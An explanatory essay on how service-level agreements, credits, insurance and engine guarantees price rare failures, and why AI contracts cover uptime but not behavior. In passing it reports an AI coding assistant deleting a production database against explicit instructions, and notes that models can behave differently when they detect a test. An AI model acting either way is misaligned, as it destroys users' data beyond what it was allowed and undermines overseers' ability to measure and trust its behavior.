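# Service-level agreements and paid reliability tiers: how markets price rare failures, and why AI contracts cover uptime but not behavior

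## How a contract puts a price on a rare failure

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract in which the seller promises a measured level of service and states what it owes if it falls short. Businesses use SLAs when they depend on machines that someone else runs. Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, give back part of the bill after an outage, and engine makers give airlines guarantees about how often an engine will shut down in flight. Companies that sell access to AI models have adopted part of this practice. They guarantee that the model will answer, and sometimes how fast, but rarely that the answer will be correct or that the model will do only what the customer authorized.

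The difference bears on a common argument about AI safety: buyers will pay for reliability and sellers who cannot supply it will lose customers, so commercial pressure will make AI systems reliable even in rare cases. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, states the premise: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." But the essay does not go as far as the full conclusion. It calls for regulation to support the market, and it cites the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where companies competed by skimping on safety because other people bore the harm.

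*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kahn adds that most corporate customers will currently pay more for even a slight edge in accuracy on essential tasks, though that could change as rival models converge. But two months later, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's complaint of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work made harder to bear. The two remarks are compatible if customers mainly reward the reliability they can see. Customers can see accuracy on everyday tasks within a week of use, but they will probably never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

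### Why rare failures are the hard part

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, and 1,000 companies each give it 1,000 tasks a year. About ten companies will have a disaster each year. The other 990 will have no reason, from their own experience, to pay extra for a safer product. A seller who cut the failure rate tenfold would spare about nine companies a year, but the rest would see no difference. A shocking enough failure can also drive away customers who never had one themselves. But that pressure comes from publicity, which depends more on how dramatic a failure is than on how often failures happen.

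Test results give the market argument mixed support. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability, which combined consistency across runs, robustness to disturbance and the match between a model's confidence and its success, rose only a little. The trend was better on safety, where the newest models broke the rules of a simulated customer-service job much less often than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time can still have a good average.

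Scale makes the problem worse. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out that the public now uses language models so heavily that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen often enough to matter after release. The seller serves every buyer, so it sees these failures regularly even though each buyer rarely does.

### Availability, behavior and the terms of a contract

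Availability is whether a service responds to valid requests. A hotel chain's booking assistant fails on availability if it returns error messages for forty minutes. Behavior is what an AI system says or does when it responds. Rabanser and colleagues recount how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A monitor that checked only whether the assistant responded would have recorded that session as a success.

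The split is older than AI agents. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook for the engineers who keep its systems running, says that returning the right answer should matter for every system. But it adds that those engineers usually aren't responsible for correctness, since it often depends more on the data in the system than on the infrastructure.

A service-level objective (SLO) is a numerical target, such as 99.9% uptime in a month. According to Google's chapter, a target with no explicit consequence for missing it is almost certainly an SLO rather than an SLA. In an SLA, the usual consequence is a service credit, which is a discount on future bills. A warranty is a contractual promise about the quality of what the seller supplies, and it need not involve a number. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that third parties bring against the buyer. If the booking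 assistant leaked a guest's passport details and the guest sued the hotel, an indemnity would require the assistant's maker to pay the claim. A liability cap sets the most a seller can owe under the contract, often the fees the buyer paid in the past twelve months. Insurance moves a loss to an outside company, which charges a premium and pays when an event listed in the policy occurs.

Engineers express availability in "nines". Three nines is 99.9%, and five nines is 99.999%. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a promise of 99.5% allows outages for 0.5% of that time, or 3.6 hours. The monthly figures below follow Google's *Availability Table*, and the last column applies the same percentages to requests.

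| Availability | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month | Failed requests allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

Each nine added to an availability target cuts the allowed downtime to a tenth. Downtime is traditionally measured in minutes, but Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a time-based measure is usually not meaningful for a service spread around the world, because some part of it is nearly always up. The share of requests that succeed is a better measure.

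At some point, buyers stop caring about further gains in reliability. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a user reaches a service through a laptop, home wifi, an internet provider and the power grid, which together fail far more often than a 99.99% service does, so users don't notice the last fraction of a percent. The article lists antilock brakes and pacemakers as exceptions. Some AI behavior belongs with these exceptions, because a user would notice a deleted database even with unreliable wifi.

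Measuring reliability in nines also gives every failure equal weight. This is tolerable for outages, since one failed request does about as much harm as the next, but it is misleading for behavior because a misspelled name and a deleted database would each count as one error.

### What a failure costs, and who pays to prevent it

The standard correction is expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. A mistake that happens once in 100 tasks and costs $1 has an expected loss of one cent per task, as does a mistake that happens once in a million tasks and costs $10,000. A buyer who cared only about averages would pay the same to remove either. But someone testing the product on 1,000 tasks would see the $1 mistake about ten times and would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the $10,000 one.

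A seller has a financial reason to reduce a customer's expected loss only if failures also cost the seller money. Suppose a large customer gives an agent a million tasks a year, and the agent causes $50,000 of damage once in every 100,000 tasks. The customer expects ten failures a year and a loss of $500,000. If the seller spent $100,000 on extra checks, it could halve the failure rate and save the customer $250,000. But if the seller owes a service credit of only $1,000 per failure, preventing five failures saves it $5,000, too little to justify the checks. The checks save the seller money only if it owes more than $20,000 per failure. If it owes $50,000, the customer's full loss, it has reason to adopt every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

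In general, if a precaution prevents *m* failures, and each failure costs the buyer *C* and the seller *T*, the seller will adopt the precaution when it costs less than *mT*. The two parties together would gain from any precaution that costs less than *mC*, but the seller won't adopt those that cost between *mT* and *mC*. *T* includes lost business as well as contract payments. Google's chapter gives the example of Google Search, which has no SLA with the public, but an outage still damages the company's reputation and reduces its advertising revenue. When few customers notice a rare failure, the seller may lose little business, so most of *T* has to come from contract payments.

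A liability cap can remove the incentive that even a generous payment creates, and it does so when failures are frequent and the customer most wants the seller to prevent them. If the seller in the example owes the full $50,000 per failure, up to a cap of $120,000 a year, it pays $120,000 for either ten failures or five. The checks would then halve the customer's losses but save the seller nothing, at least in a year with the expected number of failures.

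### How many clean trials it takes

To set a price, someone has to know the failure rate, and estimating a low rate takes a great deal of testing. The basic tool is the rule of three, which says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that gives a clean run only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation is slightly high for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

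If a series of trials produces no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by the number of trials. This rule was used first in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder addressed to surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and warns against judging a technique safe because a series of operations produced no injuries. The same rule applies to a behavioral guarantee, which is a promise, backed by payment, that a defined kind of wrong output or action will stay below a stated rate. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the second requirement to about 4.7 million. At 10,000 test tasks a day, three million trials would take 300 days, and strictly speaking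 any change to the model in that time restarts the count.

Current tests are far from that scale. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts is large enough to certify a harm rate around 1%. It is nearly useless for rarer harms, because a clean run on all 520 prompts is 77% as likely when the true rate is one in 1,000 as when it is one in 2,000. Kaur also finds that even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by a factor of two once the given rate falls below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. The customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used had 26 tasks. Five flawless runs of each would leave an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate, and even that is optimistic, since repeated runs of one task are hardly independent.

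Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, and a thousand near-copies of one prompt give a tester little more information than one prompt. The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur adds a complication particular to AI: models can behave differently when they detect a test. Some published results lack the information needed for the calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures.

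Researchers are developing ways to estimate the rates of rare failures with less testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to measure how likely each test query is to trigger a bad behavior, then extrapolate from the worst queries in a set of 1,000 to the worst in a deployment of 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues need fewer trials because they concentrate them on half-written outputs that, judging by the model's internal activity, seem likely to end badly. It is unclear whether a buyer and seller would settle a bill on an extrapolation, and most buyers have no access to a model's internals to check one.

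Uncertainty about the failure rate directly affects the price. After 100,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate is three in 100,000, which means an expected loss of up to $1.50 per task if a failure costs $50,000. If the true rate is one in ten million, the expected loss is half a cent. A cautious seller would base the price on the first figure, while a confident buyer would base an offer on the second. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and they recommend combining the trial data with everything else known about the risk. That is sound advice for an engine with decades of predecessors, but the parties have much less to combine for an AI agent released last month.

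### Four conditions for a price

A contract can price a rare failure when the parties can define it, observe it, attribute it to the seller and pay for it. Downtime is easy to define and observe because a valid request either gets a response or does not, and the server's logs record which. Ordinary traffic therefore supplies millions of recorded tests at almost no cost.

Defining misbehavior takes more work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists what a contract for an AI agent would need beyond the usual terms on availability, speed and error rates, including how much uncertainty the buyer will tolerate, how to measure the coverage of checks on the agent, and how to limit costs when an agent can retry a task or delegate it. *AgentSLA* (2025) offers a formal language and quality measures for writing such agreements, but leaves the monitors needed to enforce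 the agreements to future work.

The second condition fails without such monitors. Google's chapter says that any target in an agreement must have an objective way to measure it, because otherwise disagreements will arise. Wrong answers are not logged automatically, so a person or another program has to check the output. If no one catches a failure, the seller pays nothing, even when the buyer loses a lot.

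Responsibility for a failure can be hard to assign even in uptime contracts. Google (2018) describes a customer whose buggy app floods the service with requests and exceeds the customer's quota; the provider may reasonably exclude the resulting errors from its SLA accounting. With an AI agent, the customer typically writes the instructions, supplies the data and decides which tools the agent may use, so the seller can blame a failure on many more things the customer did. *AI as Normal Technology* treats attribution as one reason markets have handled transport better than social media. A crash can be traced to a product fairly directly, while researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected their users.

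A paid guarantee works only if the buyer values the protection at more than the seller charges for carrying the risk, and the seller has the money when a claim arrives. The seller can manage claims from a thousand customers if their accidents are unrelated and spread over a year. But if those customers all use the same model, a bad update could introduce a defect that leaves the seller owing all of them in the same week.

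## Cloud hosting: what extra uptime costs and what a breach pays

Telephone engineers designed for five nines long before cloud companies sold it. When the Bell System developed its first large electronic switches in the 1960s, it aimed for no more than two hours of downtime in 40 years, or about 99.9994% availability. The engineers duplicated the critical parts of each switch so that a spare could take over when one failed. Their target would now be called an SLO. Cloud companies also rely on duplication, but they have turned such targets into SLAs.

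### One database at two levels

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a database called Aurora DSQL with a choice of two uptime promises. Under AWS's *Amazon Aurora DSQL Service Level Agreement* (2025), a customer who keeps the database in one Region gets a promise of 99.99% a month. A customer who runs linked copies in at least two Regions gets 99.999%. A Region is a group of data centers in one part of the world, such as Northern Virginia. PlanetScale, another database company, offers the same two percentages on the same basis. If AWS misses its target, it owes a credit worth a share of that month's charges for the database:

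| Monthly uptime | Credit with one Region | Credit with several Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% to just under 99.999% | none | 10% |
| 99.0% to just under 99.99% | 10% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | 100% | 100% |

AWS charges no separate fee for the stronger promise, but the customer pays for the second copy of the data. According to AWS's *How billing works in Aurora DSQL*, AWS charges the same amount again for each write it copies to the other Region. The customer also pays for storage in both Regions.

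AWS's *Amazon Aurora DSQL pricing* gives the example of a banking application with copies in Virginia and Ohio. Its monthly charges are $66.50 for database work and $16.50 for storage, a total of $83. (AWS prints a total of about $88, which doesn't match its line items.) If the bank did the same work in one Region, it would save $16 on copied writes and $8.25 on storage, and the bill would be $58.75. The second Region adds about 41%. By the same calculation, it adds 68% in AWS's other example, a gaming application, because writes and storage make up more of that bill. A second Region can at most double the database bill, but the customer also has to run its own application in both places and be able to switch between them, which costs extra.

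The two promises also count downtime differently. With several Regions, a minute counts as downtime only if the database is unavailable in all of them. A customer whose Virginia copy fails for a week gets no credit if the Ohio copy works throughout. If each Region were down 0.01% of the time and their failures were unrelated, both would be down together only 0.000001% of the time. AWS allows 0.001%, a thousand times as much. A plausible reason is that some failures will hit both Regions at once.

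### How a credit works

AWS measures Aurora DSQL's uptime minute by minute for each customer. A minute counts as downtime only if the customer sent at least 60 requests and every attempt to connect failed, or every transaction failed with an internal error. AWS's file storage service has a stricter rule. The *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement* (2023) averages error rates over five-minute intervals, so partial failures count. Suppose half of a customer's requests fail for two hours. The storage method would count one hour of downtime, which lowers uptime for a 30-day month to 99.86% and earns a 10% credit on the standard service. The database method would probably count no downtime, since some requests got through in every minute.

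Both agreements exclude failures caused by factors outside AWS's reasonable control, by the customer's own actions or equipment, or by internet problems beyond AWS's network. AWS also pays only if the customer files a claim, which probably isn't worth the effort for a $10 credit. By the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, the customer has to open a support case with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line and attach logs of the errors. For Aurora DSQL, the customer must also list the availability in every minute that fell below 100%. AWS then checks the claim against its own figures.

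The credit normally reduces future bills for the same service, so a customer who leaves because of the outage may never use it. AWS can refund the money to a credit card instead, but it doesn't have to. Unless the customer's main agreement provides otherwise, the credit is the "sole and exclusive remedy" for the failure, so the customer can't also claim for lost sales.

Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a service on this schedule and loses $100,000 for every hour the service is down. A 15-hour outage leaves 705 of the month's 720 hours, or 97.9% uptime, so the company gets a 25% credit, or $5,000. It loses $1.5 million in the outage, and the credit covers three minutes of that loss.

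| Length of outage | Monthly uptime | Credit | Customer's loss | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.99% (just under) | $2,000 | $8,300 | 24% |
| 1 hour | 99.86% | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| 15 hours | 97.9% | $5,000 | $1.5 million | 0.3% |
| 37 hours | 94.9% | $20,000 | $3.7 million | 0.5% |

The credit is a fair contribution to the cost of a brief interruption but covers almost none of the cost of a long one. It also rises in steps, so once an outage has lasted 7.2 hours, AWS owes this customer nothing more until it passes 36 hours. Between those two points, the credit adds no financial reason for AWS to hurry.

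### What the customer is paying for

These numbers support the objection that credits are too small to put a price on failure. AWS's published SLAs support it too. They apply the same 10%, 25% and 100% steps to databases, video streaming and Bedrock, its service for AI models. Some services differ a little, but the credit always depends on the customer's bill, not on what an hour of downtime costs that customer. Buyers of five nines also get the same percentage as other customers when AWS misses the target, except in the narrow band between the two targets. If they were paying for compensation, AWS would presumably offer them a larger percentage.

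Credits look larger from AWS's side, because many customers can claim at once when a Region fails. A 10% credit to all of them is a tenth of a month's revenue from the affected service there. For the same reason, AWS could hardly promise to cover full losses. The customer in the example lost 75 times its monthly bill in 15 hours. If every customer in the Region lost as much relative to its bill, full compensation would take more than six years of the Region's revenue.

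A better answer to the objection is that customers pay for uptime by buying redundancy. On a $20,000 monthly bill, the 41% surcharge for a second Region in the banking example comes to about $8,300 a month, or $99,000 a year. If outages used up exactly the time each promise allows, the second Region would save 3.9 minutes of downtime a month, worth $6,500 to this customer, which is less than the surcharge. But a single 15-hour outage costs $1.5 million, so the second Region pays for itself if it prevents one every 15 years. The customer is paying for protection against rare, long outages, and the amount it is willing to pay is a much better measure of that protection's value than the credit is. The customer can also test the redundancy by switching off one copy and checking that the other takes over.

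AWS sometimes promises more uptime only to customers who take precautions. For the Chime SDK, a set of tools for adding voice and video calls to other software, it promises 99.99% to customers who have completed AWS's review of their system design and 99.9% to everyone else. Aurora DSQL's higher promise applies only if the customer makes reasonable efforts to use the working Region when the other fails.

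Defenders of SLAs can also point to the public record of failures, which gives a cloud company a reputation to protect. AWS promises to publish a summary after any failure with broad and significant impact on customers, and to keep it available for at least five years. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues used news reports and companies' own accounts to study 597 outages at 32 internet services. They found that redundant systems still failed because detecting a fault, switching to the backup and running on it all have to work. But a five-minute outage can breach a 99.99% promise and earn a credit without appearing in any public summary, so a buyer can't use the summaries to work out how often AWS misses its targets.

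### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular Region, tested both the credits and the redundancy. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it lasted about 14.5 hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. It started in DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services depend on.

The cause was a flaw in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, kept separate for safety, apply them. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old plan when another copy finished applying a much newer one. The slow copy had checked that its plan was the latest only when it started, so it overwrote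 the new plan with the old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan while clearing away outdated ones, which left DynamoDB's address blank. The software couldn't repair it, so engineers had to step in.

DynamoDB was back within three hours, but the systems that start new rented servers had built up a backlog and took until early afternoon to recover fully. Servers that were already running kept running. CyberCube, a company that models computer risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million. The wide range shows how hard it is to measure the harm even when everyone agrees the service was down.

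The compensation owed under the contract was much easier to calculate. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* promises 99.99% uptime in one Region and 99.999% for "global tables", which keep copies in several. An interruption of 2 hours and 52 minutes leaves October's uptime at roughly 99.6%, which earns a 10% credit. A shop that spent $5,000 on DynamoDB in Virginia that month could claim about $500. AWS apologized in its summary and listed the repairs it would make, but announced no payments beyond the usual credits. Customers and their insurers bore the rest of the loss.

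DynamoDB's redundancy mostly worked. Customers with global tables could still use their copies in other Regions, though changes took longer to pass to and from Virginia. But Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, checked a common type of login in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half customers anywhere in the world couldn't log in that way. AWS also switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, which suggests that other Regions had been exposed to the same rare accident. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate among engineers about spreading systems over several Regions or leaving the public cloud.

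### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike concerns a failure that a second Region could not have prevented. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks, and many Windows machines crashed. The update could do this damage without any hosting service going down. A backup data center running the same software could have received the same update and crashed too. Copies of an AI model have the same weakness because they share the same flaws.

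Delta canceled 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reported that the airline put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike's lawyer argues that the contract limits damages to single-digit millions of dollars. That would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

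Delta hopes to get around the limit by proving gross negligence, which means a failure to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse it. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to go ahead in May 2025. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe held that this was enough to state a claim under "the indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, but Delta still has to prove the allegation. She also let a computer trespass claim proceed and dismissed a fraud claim over statements made before the two companies signed their contract in June 2022.

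CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to April 30, 2026 lists no later ruling on Delta's own claims, and the two sides were still gathering evidence at that point (CrowdStrike, 2026). Passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence over delayed and canceled flights, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case on May 20, 2026. So no court has yet decided whether the liability cap will hold against a loss more than 50 times its size.

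The incident has been expensive for CrowdStrike even without a judgment. The annual figures in its *Commitments and Contingencies* and the later quarterly report together show about $196 million in related expenses through April 2026, including legal and professional fees, after subtracting expected insurance payments. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects insurance to cover all of them. It also gave customers what it calls commitment packages. A major failure can therefore cost a seller a great deal outside its contracts, but most of the $196 million did not go to repaying customers' losses.

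### Insurance that pays by the hour

A customer can also insure losses that the contract doesn't cover. Conventional policies pay for losses the customer can prove, which can take years. Southwest Airlines had a computer failure in 2016 that disrupted travel for about 475,000 customers. One of its insurers had agreed to cover up to $10 million of losses above $50 million, but refused to pay because it calculated that losses hadn't reached that threshold. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reports that in January 2026 a court was still deciding which losses counted. The CrowdStrike incident has led to a similar dispute. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, an insurer told a court that it owes United Airlines nothing because others have already compensated the airline in full.

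Parametric insurance avoids the argument over losses by paying a fixed sum when a measured event occurs. Parametrix, which specializes in cloud outages, sells cover that pays an agreed amount for each hour of downtime. Suppose the company that loses $100,000 an hour buys a policy paying $50,000 for each full hour after the first two, up to $500,000. After a 15-hour outage, it would receive the full $500,000, which is a third of its loss and 100 times its service credit. If the insurer expected one such outage every ten years, it would have to charge at least $50,000 a year, plus its expenses and profit. The second Region in the earlier example cost about $99,000 a year, but it could prevent the entire loss.

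With hourly cover, the payout depends heavily on how the policy defines downtime. Under this policy, the October 2025 outage would have paid nothing if the trigger was a failure of DynamoDB, which lasted only 52 minutes beyond the waiting period. If the trigger was trouble starting new servers, which lasted 14 hours, the policy would have paid its $500,000 limit. A customer could therefore lose a day's sales and collect nothing because it picked the wrong trigger, or collect in full without noticing any disruption. The insurer also has to manage its exposure, since every policy tied to Northern Virginia would pay out on the same day. It can limit how much cover it sells for each Region only if it knows which Regions each customer depends on.

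## Aircraft engines: shutdown guarantees and legal safety limits

Airlines can buy a guarantee on how often an engine will stop in flight. In 1999 a start-up called New Air, soon renamed JetBlue, agreed to use engines from International Aero Engines (IAE), a joint venture of several engine makers. IAE's V2500 engine powers the Airbus A320, a two-engine jet for short and medium routes. IAE guaranteed a maximum rate for workshop visits, delayed or cancelled flights, and in-flight shutdowns caused by the engines, and owed New Air a credit for each event above the agreed rate.

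A shutdown seldom causes a crash, since a twin-engine airliner can fly and land on one engine. But the crew usually has to divert, and the airline has to look after the passengers and find a replacement engine. The guarantee deals with this kind of disruption, while regulators address crashes by setting far lower limits on the failures that could cause them.

### What counts as a shutdown

Under the New Air contract, a shutdown counts if a failed engine part causes it during a scheduled revenue flight. Two shutdowns of one engine on the same flight leg, for the same problem, count once. If the airline flies the aircraft again without fixing the problem and the engine stops again, the second shutdown doesn't count, so IAE doesn't pay for the airline's neglect.

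The contract also excludes failures caused by poor maintenance, misuse, accidents, other companies' parts, foreign material or war. IAE decides whether an exclusion applies, but its decision has to be reasonable. If a bird flies into an engine and stops it, the shutdown doesn't count, but the resulting workshop visit counts toward the separate guarantee on workshop visits.

New Air had to report each shutdown within 30 days, on a form that an IAE representative checked first, and to report its flight hours every month. Once a year, the contract compares the number of shutdowns with the number that the guaranteed rate allows:

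credit = (*A* − *G*) × payment per shutdown

Here *A* is the number of eligible shutdowns since the guarantee began, and *G* is the guaranteed rate multiplied by the engines' total flight hours, rounded to a whole number. IAE pays nothing at the end of the first year. From the second year it pays interim credits, which it takes back if later years bring the cumulative rate down.

The guaranteed rate also depends on how the airline flies. IAE assumed flights averaging at least 1.4 hours, takeoffs averaging 20% below full thrust, no more than 3,500 flight hours a year per aircraft, and takeoff temperatures close to normal. Takeoff wears an engine more than cruising does, so an airline with shorter flights or higher-thrust takeoffs would have more failures per hour. If New Air's flying didn't match these assumptions, IAE could adjust the rate. When the two companies replaced the guarantee in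 2001, they raised the minimum average flight to 1.9 hours and the annual limit to 3,800 hours, and lowered the average thrust reduction to 15%.

An engine shutdown is therefore easier to price than most failures. The crew can't miss it, the airline has to log it, and mechanics can usually find the broken part. The airline's conduct matters too, but the contract can describe the relevant conduct in a few numbers that the airline already records. Nobody has a similar set of numbers for the instructions, data and tools that a customer gives an AI agent.

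### What the guarantee was worth

The public copy of the New Air contract omits the guaranteed rates and the payments as confidential. An earlier contract between International Aero Engines (IAE) and Midway Airlines, *V2500 General Terms of Sale* (1995), includes them. Midway was buying four aircraft, and the guarantees ran for five years. If each aircraft flew 3,160 hours a year, the most IAE assumed, the eight engines would fly about 126,000 hours in that time.

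| Event | Guaranteed rate | Number allowed in five years | Credit for each one above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown in flight | 0.020 per 1,000 engine hours | 3 | $10,000 |
| Workshop visit | 0.110 per 1,000 engine hours | 14 | $30,000 |
| Delay of more than 15 minutes, or cancellation | 0.180 per 100 departures | about 76 | $10,000 |

The guaranteed shutdown rate is one per 50,000 engine hours, or about 16 years of flying for one of Midway's engines. A fleet as small as Midway's has too few shutdowns to show whether IAE kept its promise. If shutdowns are independent and the engines exactly meet the guaranteed rate, there is still about a one-in-four chance of a fourth shutdown, which would trigger a credit. If the engines fail twice as often as promised, there is about a one-in-four chance that Midway gets no credit. Unlike Midway, IAE could average out its luck over many airlines.

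The credits also don't reflect danger. A fourth shutdown earned Midway $10,000, the same as an excess delay of 16 minutes and a third of what it got for an excess workshop visit. If one broken part caused a shutdown, a cancellation and a workshop visit, Midway could claim under only one of the guarantees. It had to spend the credit on parts, chosen jointly with IAE, that would correct the problem. A cloud customer, by contrast, can spend its credit on more of the same service.

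Midway paid no separate fee for the guarantees. It gave up all other claims against IAE over defective engines, including negligence claims, in return for the guarantees and the other remedies in the contract. The contract records that the two companies agreed on the engine price with both the guarantees and this waiver in mind. The engine price therefore includes the price of the shutdown guarantee, but nobody can separate the two.

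International Aero Engines' *V2500 General Terms of Sale* (2004), a contract with Atlantic Coast Airlines, still lists the same three guarantees. So does the company's *Amended and Restated General Terms of Sale*, a 2008 contract for the aircraft of Grupo TACA, a Central American airline group. Both add a guarantee on engine removals at remote sites. The public copies omit many of the commercial terms, so they don't show whether the payments grew.

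### Paying by the flight hour

A $10,000 credit gives an engine maker little reason to prevent a shutdown, especially if the maker also sells the repair. Under a traditional maintenance contract, the airline pays for labor and parts each time an engine needs work. Spare parts carry high profit margins, so the maker can earn more from an engine that breaks more often.

Payment by the flight hour reverses this. The airline pays a fixed amount for every hour an engine flies, and the maker covers the repairs. Rolls-Royce pioneered the idea and sells it as Power by the Hour. IAE offered Midway a ten-year plan at $98 per engine flight hour in January 1995 dollars, or about $2.5 million a year for eight engines flying 3,160 hours each. The plan covered most workshop labor and parts, changes that safety regulators ordered, and damage from birds, hail and runway gravel. It did not cover insured accident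 damage, damage from misuse, or the replacement of disks and shafts that had reached the end of their permitted life.

This raises *T*, the seller's cost per failure, from a small credit to roughly the full cost of the repair. The seller also loses its hourly fee if the aircraft can't fly. But the airline still bears the cost of its own lost sales. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates that an unplanned engine removal can cost the operator of a large, full airliner hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

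Payment by the hour can also make the airline less careful, because it no longer pays for the wear it causes. Economists call this problem double moral hazard when both seller and buyer affect the risk, so that fully protecting either one makes that party less careful. IAE's plan for Midway addressed it by making the $98 rate conditional on flight length, thrust and yearly hours, as the shutdown guarantee was. Midway also had to report its flight hours, flight cycles and thrust every 30 days.

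### Did engines become more reliable?

In theory, then, payment by the hour could make engines more or less reliable. It might also make no difference, because a bad enough failure hurts the maker anyway. Guajardo and colleagues give the example of a Rolls-Royce engine that blew out on a Qantas flight in 2010, after which both companies' share prices fell by roughly 10%. Industry opinion was also divided. In a 2008 aerospace survey they quote, 33% of respondents had evidence that such contracts improved performance or cut costs, 36% had none, and the rest thought it was too early to tell.

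Guajardo and colleagues tested the question with Rolls-Royce's records of engine removals between July 2002 and July 2007. The data covered 763 engines with at least one removal, but the main analysis used only the 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had at least one unplanned removal. About 79% of these engines were on hourly contracts, and the rest were on traditional ones. The researchers measured reliability as the average number of hours an engine flew between unplanned removals.

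The raw averages were close, at 6,575 hours for engines on hourly contracts and 6,016 for the others. An ordinary regression, which adjusts for factors such as the engine's age and the airline's fleet size, put the effect of the contract at 30 hours, or practically zero.

But the airlines had chosen their own contracts. A fixed hourly price most benefits an airline that expects to work its engines hard, just as health insurance most benefits a person who expects to be ill. If such airlines tended to choose hourly contracts, their engines would have been less reliable to begin with, and a simple comparison would hide any improvement.

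Guajardo and colleagues therefore estimated two equations. The first predicts which contract an airline will choose from the size of its fleet, the number of engine models it owns, whether it is American, and how long the engine model has been on the market. The second predicts reliability and includes a correction term calculated from the first. This term is meant to account for traits missing from the data, such as rough handling, that could affect both the choice of contract and the failure rate.

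With the correction, hourly contracts added 2,525 flight hours between unplanned removals (95% confidence interval: 882 to 4,168). Alternative versions of the model gave estimates of about 25% to 40%. Part of the gain seems to come from more planned maintenance, since engines on hourly contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals in the period, compared with 0.35 for other engines. An effect remained after adjusting for planned removals, which suggests Rolls-Royce also did more careful work on each visit.

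The evidence is good but not decisive. Almost the whole effect appears only after the correction, so the result depends on whether the correction is right. The best test would use a factor that pushed airlines toward one contract but did not affect engine reliability. The study has no such factor, because everything that predicts the choice of contract could also affect reliability, so it relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the hidden traits.

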